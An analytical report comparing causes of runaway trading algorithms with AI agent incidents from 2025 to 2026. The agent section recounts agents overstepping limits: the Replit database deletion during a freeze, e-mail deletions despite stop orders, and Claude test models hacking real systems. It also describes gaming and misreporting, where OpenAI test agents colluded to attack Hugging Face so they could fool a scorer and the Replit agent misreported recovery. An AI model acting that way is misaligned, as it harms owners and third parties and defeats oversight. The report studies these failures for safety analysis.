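Several cases fall outside the rule. Nobody has publicly explained what produced the erroneous orders at Merrill Lynch, or whether a program sent Hertshten's looping messages. Citigroup's November 2020 hedge traded too little, and Interactive Brokers' price filter kept customers from trading. Kim's two strategies would add a sixth deployment error, but it isn't clear that Kim would have stopped them on seeing the prices flicker.

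A lead of five to two is weak evidence that one kind of failure is more common. If the two kinds were equally common, seven incidents would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 45 percent of the time.

### How the count moves

| Way of counting | Deployment error | Omitted constraint | Input error | Implementation defect | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each incident once | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
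| Each firm once | 4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Without the NYSE | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Disputed cases read in favour of omissions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Disputed cases read in favour of deployment errors | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Known losses, in millions of dollars | 511 | 19 | 48 | – | – |

Counting each firm once changes little. Knight's two deployment errors become one, and each of Citigroup's three incidents counts as a third.

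Recoding the incidents matters much more. If colleagues at Goldman and Infinium had approved the faulty settings without noticing the mistakes, those two incidents would be implementation defects. Knight's test data and the NYSE's leftover quotes could count as wrong inputs. If the delay in CPT's data was ordinary, its program lacked a constraint. Citigroup's router in 2021 may have been following an approved rule that set no limit on how many times it could resend orders. On these readings, omitted constraints outnumber deployment errors four to one, and the only remaining deployment error is Knight's 2012 failure.

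The opposite readings are also possible. The fund group may have been unwilling to accept any limit on its selling in 2010, which would make the loss a risk it took. Citigroup's 2018 trade would be excluded if a single order isn't enough to count as a runaway. An unapproved change may have set off the router in 2021, and CPT's data feed may have broken down. If all these readings were correct, deployment errors would lead by six to none. The readings in the first row of the table are more likely, but the lead depends on a few unpublished facts.

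When failures are weighted by loss, deployment errors account for 88 percent of the known total, but Knight's router alone accounts for 80 percent. Without it, deployment errors cost about $51 million, input errors $48 million and omitted constraints $19 million. The losses also depend on which trades the exchanges cancelled afterwards, as in Goldman's case.

A broader inclusion rule would add cases in which an omitted constraint was expensive. Interactive Brokers paid customers $82.57 million in compensation, part of it because its margin cap had no provision for negative prices. In May 2012, Nasdaq's software for setting the opening price of newly listed shares failed when Facebook went public, although Nasdaq had tested it for hundreds of hours. Investors could still change their orders during the calculation, and each change made the program start again, so it looped until staff intervened.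 The omitted constraint was presumably a rule to stop accepting changes once the calculation had begun.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that, as a result, some investors could not tell whether they had bought any shares, so they entered their orders repeatedly. UBS reportedly lost more than $350 million, and Knight lost $35.4 million. If all these sums count as losses from omitted constraints, the total for omissions rises to about $487 million, close to the total for deployment errors. That total overstates the losses from omissions, because Interactive Brokers' price filter caused some of its customers' losses and UBS's repeated orders added to its own.

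Deployment errors also look less important when failures are weighted by their effect on the market. The futures sale of 2010, Everbright's purchases and Citigroup's mistaken basket all coincided with moves of several percent in whole share indices, and none of them began with a deployment error. Knight moved some prices just as sharply, but only in individual stocks. This is probably because the firms in the first three cases were trading a basket of shares or a whole index, whereas Knight's router and Goldman's matching engine sent faulty orders in whatever securities were in the queue. A deployment error in a program that trades an index could do just as much damage. It is also unfair to blame the missing limit for the entire crash of 2010.

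The backstops suggest a different answer from the triggers. Knight (twice), CPT and Citigroup in 2022 lacked a control that would have stopped the orders, and Goldman's price check was far too loose before the market opened. Everbright's limit and Citigroup's duplicate check existed but failed, apparently because of implementation defects. Among the failed backstops, omissions therefore outnumber apparent implementation defects by about five to two, and there is no confirmed deployment error.

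An audit at Citigroup supports the same conclusion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's internal auditors reported in June 2018 on 19 controls at its Delta One business, which sent the mistaken basket four years later. They judged the design of four controls to be ineffective but found that all 19 operated as intended. Sixteen of the 19 were manual, so the result is weak evidence about software, but it suggests that a firm's controls can operate as intended even when some are poorly designed.

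### Failures without a published explanation

All these counts depend on which failures become public. Most of the detail comes from enforcement orders, which focus on missing controls rather than triggers. In a footnote to its Knight order, the SEC summarizes three earlier cases against stock exchanges, citing limits in a system's design, weak procedures and a compliance department that had no role in running market data systems. None of the summaries identifies a triggering event.

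Enforcement orders of this kind probably undercount failures caused by omitted constraints, because selling without a price limit breaks no rule. The futures sale of 2010 became public because the whole market crashed and two regulators investigated. If the same program had sold at poor prices on a quiet afternoon, the fund group would have recorded only a high trading cost.

Such costs can add up. Suppose a fund sells $20 million of shares on each of ten days a year without a price limit, and each time gets 1 percent less than it would have accepted beforehand. It loses $2 million a year, nearly as much as Citigroup lost in the 2018 auction, but nobody investigates the loss. Most scheduled orders in ITG's figures had no price limit, so this could happen often.

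Events that hurt many firms can also go unexplained. In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer lost record sums within days, and one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent of its value in a week. None of the funds would discuss its losses publicly at the time. Researchers later simulated a typical strategy and inferred that somebody had probably sold a large portfolio quickly, which drove down prices for every fund with similar holdings. The programs may have been working as approved, but outsiders couldn't check.

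Firms also have reasons to hide deployment errors, and their first explanations can mislead. The day after Knight's failure, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Bloomberg TV that the new software had a "fairly major bug". Two months later, the Chicago Fed still called the cause a software malfunction. On that evidence, the incident would have been classified as an implementation defect. The SEC disclosed the problem with the eighth server in its order, more than a year after the event, so the only well-established deployment error in the table rests on an unusually thorough investigation.

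An incident on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken in November 2026 shows how little the public may learn. Cole (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades* that heavy selling began in Kraken's Canadian-dollar markets at about 20:00 UTC on 20 November. Twelve hours later, Bitcoin traded there at C$24,250, or about US$16,900, which was 71 percent below its price elsewhere. Ethereum, Solana and the major stablecoins also traded at unusual prices. In the worst 15 minutes, sellers sold about 10.69 bitcoins in 122 trades at less than the equivalent of $20,000 each. Compared with prices elsewhere, they gave up between $400,000 and $450,000.

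Kraken said its platform had processed orders correctly and it had found no sign of a breach. It let the trades stand. Its statement makes a fault in the exchange less likely but does not explain why anybody sold at those prices. The sales could have come from a program that lacked a price limit, had a faulty update or used a wrong exchange rate. A shortage of buyers might also have produced those prices without any runaway program. By 22 November, Kraken had not confirmed any trader, algorithm or market maker as the cause, so the incident can't go in the table.

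Suppose that one deployment error in ten gets a published explanation, but only one omitted constraint in forty. The five published deployment errors would then represent 50 in total, and the two published omitted constraints would represent 80. Omitted constraints would be more common whenever they were less than 40 percent as likely as deployment errors to be publicly explained, which seems quite possible. If Merrill Lynch's 15 or more unexplained disruptions shared a trigger, they would also outweigh all the cases in the table.

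The best evidence on hidden incidents comes from interviews that Chicago Fed researchers held in 2012 with more than 30 people and firms, including software vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchanges. Every exchange they interviewed had experienced at least one errant algorithm, as had two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money and two of the four clearing brokers, which guarantee customers' trades. Only four of the incidents in the table had happened by then. The researchers found that errant algorithms were more common than they had expected and that there were "no clear patterns as to their cause".

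That last finding makes it hard to answer confidently either way, though the interviews offer some support for the engineers. A few firms said they changed old code and put it into live trading within minutes. At one firm, somebody fixing the code behind an errant algorithm introduced a bug that caused a second errant algorithm. The second runaway followed a change to live software, as the engineers would predict, but if the firm installed the correction as approved, the bug was an implementation defect, not a deployment error.

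Firms also left out some limits deliberately. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems told the researchers in interviews that they applied fewer checks to some strategies to trade faster. A loss that follows from such a choice is an accepted risk, even though from outside the program looks the same as one whose limits were omitted by mistake.

One exchange told the researchers that it could detect an errant algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up a position. The trading firm might notice the position, but some firms could not add up their exposure across markets, and when a firm used several brokers, none of them could see its total exposure. Either kind of fault can cause a slow runaway, so the absence of such cases from the records doesn't clearly make one fault look more common than it is.

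Deployment errors are probably a more common trigger than omitted constraints among trading failures that have a public explanation. Whether the same is true of all trading failures is unknown.

### Why factories and online services differ

The strongest numerical evidence that omissions are more common comes from industry. The HSE study of control systems, which is mostly a guide to avoiding preventable defects, attributes each of its 34 incidents to one primary cause. FMLink gives the percentage for each cause, so the approximate number of incidents can be calculated.

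| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Deployment errors could account for as few as two of these incidents or for nine or more, since a change after commissioning may be a faulty installation or a bad idea installed correctly. Specification errors are more common on either count. When HSE reissued the study in 2003, it considered the findings still valid despite advances in technology. But HSE had chosen cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, which may have favored missing requirements because they illustrate this well.

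Omitted constraints triggered two of the 11 trading incidents, or 18 percent, compared with 44 percent for specification in the industrial study. If the true shares were equal, groups this small would still show a gap at least that wide in the same direction about 12 percent of the time by chance.

Some of the gap also comes from how the categories are defined. A specification for an industrial control system normally covers its safety functions, so a missing safeguard can count as inadequate specification regardless of what triggered the accident. Citigroup's mistaken basket would probably count as inadequate specification by that standard. If CPT's program were included as well, the trading total would be four of 11, or 36 percent.

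Google's figures rank changes first because they classify outages by trigger, and they include changes that engineers approved and installed correctly. By that standard, all five deployment errors in trading count, making up 45 percent of the trading cases, compared with 68 percent of Google's outages. When Google ranks outages by root cause, deployment planning accounts for only a small share. The public reports that Bunschoten collected are too vague to resolve the difference.

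The actual mix of failures probably differs between industries too, because they change their systems at very different rates. As an invented example, suppose that one change in 500 causes a deployment error, and that a system meets five unusual situations a year, each with a 1 percent chance of exposing a missing limit. Every system then averages 0.05 omission failures a year. A factory that changes its controls five times a year averages 0.01 deployment errors, or one for every five omission failures. A trading firm with 50 changes a year has two deployment errors for every omission failure, and an online service with 500 has twenty. Equally careful engineers in different industries could therefore disagree about which failure is normal because their experience differs.

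Actual error rates also vary. A firm that frequently releases software has more practice and can afford better tools for catching mistakes, which lowers the risk of each change. Omitted constraints pose a particular difficulty in trading because an unusual market affects every firm's programs at the same time. A selling program with no limit on its pace is likely to need one just when other programs are selling too, whereas a factory that meets a situation its designers overlooked usually does so alone.

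## Failures of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending a payment, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. The user typically states a goal in ordinary language and leaves the steps to the model. The trading programs in the earlier incidents followed fixed rules. Unlike Knight's router, which ran the wrong code, an agent can correctly interpret an instruction to stop and still keep buying.

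### A limit that the program can ignore

An execution algorithm with a price limit in its code stops at that price every time, provided the code works. An AI agent given a limit in its instructions considers it along with everything else it has read. The model may misjudge the situation and cross the limit without noticing, or it may recognise the limit and cross it anyway. Both count as learned misbehaviour if nothing else was at fault. An engineer could have found and repaired the change that broke Power Peg's counter, which was an implementation defect, but learned misbehaviour comes from training, so there may be no faulty line of code to find.

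It also becomes harder to say whether the harm would have happened with the system running as approved, because a model given the same task twice may do harm only once. The answer is now a probability. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, estimated it for 96 reported incidents. They used AI agents to rebuild each scene offline, with the hazard that the report blamed, and nearly always to build a control that lacked only that hazard. They then ran several models on both versions and compared the results:

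effect of the hazard = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused the reported harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, so the hazard raised the rate by about 18 percentage points. Across five models from four companies, the rate was between 18 and 33 percent with the hazard and at most 1 percent without it. The harm almost never occurred without the hazard, but the models avoided it in most runs where the hazard was present. A report on such an incident can therefore truthfully attribute it to either the model's surroundings or the model itself.

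### Lobstar Wilde's gift

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, about 52.4 million tokens. The stranger had asked for 4 units of another currency, SOL, worth a little over $300. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and access to trading software, and told it to do whatever it wanted.

Pash described the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. Days earlier, strangers had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent had developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online. Then a faulty message made its conversation record impossible to load, and Pash started a new session. The agent kept its files but lost any information that was only in the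 conversation, including that it already owned 52 million tokens. It relearned the habit from its old transcripts, but not the size of its holding. When the next request came, it bought about $300 of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the purchase, and sent it all.

HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, reported a different theory from an X user called Branch, who thought the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but put the decimal point three places too far to the right. Branch got that number by working backwards from the transfer, so it is not independent evidence of what the agent intended. The theory also requires that a thousand times the intended gift happened to equal the wallet's entire balance. Pash's account explains why the agent sent exactly that amount.

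The size of the loss is also uncertain. The agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars, HodlFM at $441,788, and Pash at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens about fifteen minutes later for about $40,000, probably because there were few buyers. The higher figures are the whole holding multiplied by a market price at which nobody could have sold it.

The incident is hard to label, but learned misbehaviour, in the form of a misjudgement, seems the best fit. The agent could have noticed the problem, because $300 buys about 36,000 tokens at the price HodlFM used, and the wallet held nearly 1,500 times as many. The balance the agent saw was correct, so nobody had supplied a wrong value. The session did lack a fact, but calling that an input error stretches the term. Pash restarted the agent deliberately, knowing that it would lose its conversation, so the installation was the one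 he meant to run.

But there is a good case for calling the failure an omitted constraint. Pash describes memory loss as a common problem with such agents. If it is part of normal operation, the system caused the harm while working as approved, and a limit on each transfer would have prevented most of that harm. A limit of $1,000 would hardly have interfered with an agent whose gifts were a few hundred dollars each. According to HodlFM, Pash had told the agent to "make no mistakes", an instruction too vague for a program to enforce.

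Wang and colleagues also rebuilt this incident. GPT-5.6-luna did not overpay in any of 60 runs, and only Llama-3.1-8B, an older, weaker model, repeated the error. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make this mistake. But they describe the hazard as a token amount in the wrong unit, so they seem to have tested something close to Branch's theory. Their result is little evidence of how a current model would behave after losing its memory.

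Some of the other losses in this field were thefts. In March 2025, according to HodlFM, an attacker got into the control panel of a trading agent called aixbt and had it transfer $106,200 of cryptocurrency. This was an input error because the instruction did not come from the owner. An agent that follows false orders may be working as designed, so the repair is to secure the control panel.

### A database deleted during a freeze

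In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that they could not be recovered. Lemkin restored them himself, according to Fortune (2025).

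Lemkin had included the limit in his instructions, so from his side this was learned misbehaviour. But Replit's product used a single database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit had designed it that way, so the installation was the one its maker approved, but it lacked a barrier between the two kinds of data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the databases automatically. From Replit's side, the incident looks more like an omitted constraint. The test depends on what "the owner" would have endorsed, so it works less well when one company builds the agent and somebody else gives it orders.

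Wang and colleagues' reconstruction supports the view that the shared database was at fault. In it, running the software's tests recreates a table in the live database, so an agent that tests its own work erases the records. Current models erased them in about half of the sessions. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, the records remained intact in all 15 sessions.

These models caused the deletion by mistake, whereas Lemkin's agent said that it had panicked and knowingly broken its instructions. A model's description of its own motives is weak evidence, especially from an agent that had just been wrong about the recovery. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that agents often fail to recognize the danger. When a warning after each step named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Restating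 the rule did not prevent most of the harm. If Lemkin's agent was similar, a note that the tests would erase live data might have helped, but a twelfth warning in capitals would not have.

An instruction can also disappear before the model acts. In early 2026, a safety director at Meta told an assistant built on the OpenClaw software only to suggest which e-mails to delete. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistant shortened its conversation record to make room, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 e-mails. A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows the user ordering it to stop while it kept issuing commands. As with the counter in Power Peg, the owner had set a limit and the software dropped it. Losing the instruction was probably an implementation defect. The agent disregarded the orders to stop only if the model had received them before it sent its next commands.

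### Test models on the real internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In the exercise Anthropic described in its first report, on 30 July, the model received a fictional scenario and had to find a piece of secret information on another machine by any method. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

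| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was in a simulation | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | The network was a replica of the whole internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
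| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revises that view and faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing the task recklessly.

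The second report relies partly on reruns, in which investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in its record, changed the evidence it saw, and watched what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the signs that the internet was real were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

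The prompts also never specified which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic would surely have endorsed limiting it to specified systems. The reruns suggest this limit might well have protected Opus 4.7's target, but it is much less clear that it would have stopped Mythos 5.

By the first question, the misconfiguration was a deployment error and none of this was an omitted constraint, because the approved test had no internet connection and could not have harmed outsiders. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Learned misbehaviour should also be recorded as a second trigger, because a model that took the evidence seriously and stopped early would have done little or no harm on the same open connection. Unlike in the invented pension fund case, the losses cannot be divided between the two faults, because neither would have done this damage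 alone.

An incident in Britain helps to distinguish omitted constraints from deployment errors. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. That access was not a deployment error, because the testers had approved it, but the prompt may have been at fault. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the institute as reporting runs in which a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe incorrectly that its task had no solution.

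### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Several hundred of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main independent source is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

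Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared system, and about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

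The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. This is a clearer case of learned misbehaviour than Lobstar Wilde's gift or the Replit deletion, where the agents may not have understood what they were doing. The environment also contributed. The impossible tasks were a defect in the test, and the shared system was apparently never designed to keep its users apart, although OpenAI wanted them isolated. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone had installed the wrong version of anything. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026), so nobody was in a position to stop them.

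METR's three investigators had six days on site, focused on events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but METR did not examine how OpenAI had prepared or supervised the test.

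As with the volume loop of 2010, testing one program alone could not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues recreated only the first step, with 70 agents on a closed network. Half of them could not finish because they lacked a key. A line in a settings file mentioned a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key used it to ask for help. When the line mentioned a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents used the board to ask for help. In another run, the instructions forbade agents to message one another, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. This shows that a written rule may achieve little compared with removing the board. It doesn't show that the rule made matters worse, because that run also included an extra sentence about scoring.

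### What the published counts measure

No published count of agent failures shows which category dominates. The figures that seem closest to an answer come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues, which studied groups of agents working together. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that study's early results as 41.77 percent "specification issues", 36.94 percent misalignment between agents, and 21.30 percent poor checking of results. These figures could easily be misread as showing that missing limits are the main problem.

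But the specification category covers much more than omitted constraints. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the later version of the study covers 1,642 records from seven systems and calls the category "system design issues". The category includes violations of a task or role specification as well as missing stopping conditions (*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, 2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines one type in this category as an agent ignoring explicit instructions, which is learned misbehaviour. Only a missing stopping condition is clearly an omitted constraint. Another type, in a different category, is an agent that stops too early, so some of the failures are not runaway incidents.

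Wang and colleagues sorted 199 incidents by root cause, which is closer to what is needed. Of those incidents, 72 had done real harm outside tests and demonstrations.

| Root cause | All 199 | The 72 with real harm | Nearest category here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions planted in a web page, e-mail or other content | 82 | 2 | Input error |
| Took a drastic step without a confirmation or limit | 27 | 21 | Omitted constraint |
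| Left its scope in pursuit of its goal | 27 | 10 | Learned misbehaviour |
| Acted on the wrong file, database, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | Unclear |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 8 | 7 | Learned misbehaviour |
| Other, including malicious or altered tools | 30 | 9 | Mixed |

Planted instructions are the most common problem in the full list but are rare among the harmful incidents, because most planted-instruction cases are researchers' demonstrations. Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker.

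The result depends on how one classifies the 23 cases in which an agent acted on the wrong thing. If the models misjudged, learned misbehaviour accounts for 40 of the 72 incidents. If the owners should have put live data off limits, omitted constraints account for 44. If faulty settings pointed the agents at the wrong place, deployment errors are the most common cause, with 23 incidents, compared with 21 for omitted constraints and 17 for learned misbehaviour. The 23 cases presumably have a mixture of these causes, but the labels don't show the proportions.

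The study's rules also affect its result. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the vendor's own infrastructure failed or the agent made no harmful decision, so a failure like Knight's could not appear. They used the label for a missing confirmation or limit only when no other label applied, which probably lowers the count of omitted constraints. When a different AI model relabelled the 72 incidents, it assigned the same root cause to 55 and a different one to 17, a much larger number than the two incidents separating the largest groups.

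The list has only ten incidents involving payments and trading. Four involved planted instructions, and four involved a missing confirmation or limit. In one, the agent got the recipient or amount wrong, and in the other, someone persuaded it to act.

Other collections have different gaps. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. Many of these look like omitted constraints, but a catalogue about budgets was bound to include them. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers 13,602 faults in 40 agent systems, but these are software faults, counted whether or not a runaway followed. *The CASE Framework* (2026) has a separate code for operational causes, which other schemes lack, but the code covers both faulty deployments and missing monitoring, so it mixes triggers with missing backstops.

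*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* covers 22 incidents, only one of which happened in ordinary use. In six, the agent could not complete the task within the permitted scope, and in 13 it carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Most owners would endorse an instruction to stop and report an impossible task, so some of these cases may combine an omitted constraint with learned misbehaviour.

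In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records and found 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. They warn that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates. Its contents depend heavily on what people were looking for. More than half of the records (285) are security flaws that researchers or vendors disclosed, and only five of these involved real harm.

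No incident database is complete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two large public databases. One had 20 and the other 16, with six in both, for a total of 30 distinct incidents. If the databases had collected incidents independently, the estimated total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, and they would have missed more than 40 percent. The share missed is probably higher, because both databases rely on public reports and tend to include the same prominent cases.

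First reports of AI agent failures are often wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of 253 records after checking them against better sources. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The cause can also remain disputed, as it did after a 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service. Press reports blamed a coding agent that had decided to delete and recreate an environment, while Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls". The press account suggests learned misbehaviour and Amazon's suggests a deployment error, but both could be true.

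Even a complete count would describe only the models in use at the time. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents in which an agent had broken an explicit instruction, the two OpenAI models never caused the harm, while the other three caused it in 23 to 30 percent of runs. Models from one company can differ just as much. When Anthropic rebuilt a hacking exercise like those in its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates come from rebuilt tests rather than ordinary use, so they cannot be compared with the shares in the table. But they show that learned misbehaviour varies greatly between models, and a firm could change its mix of failures just by switching models.
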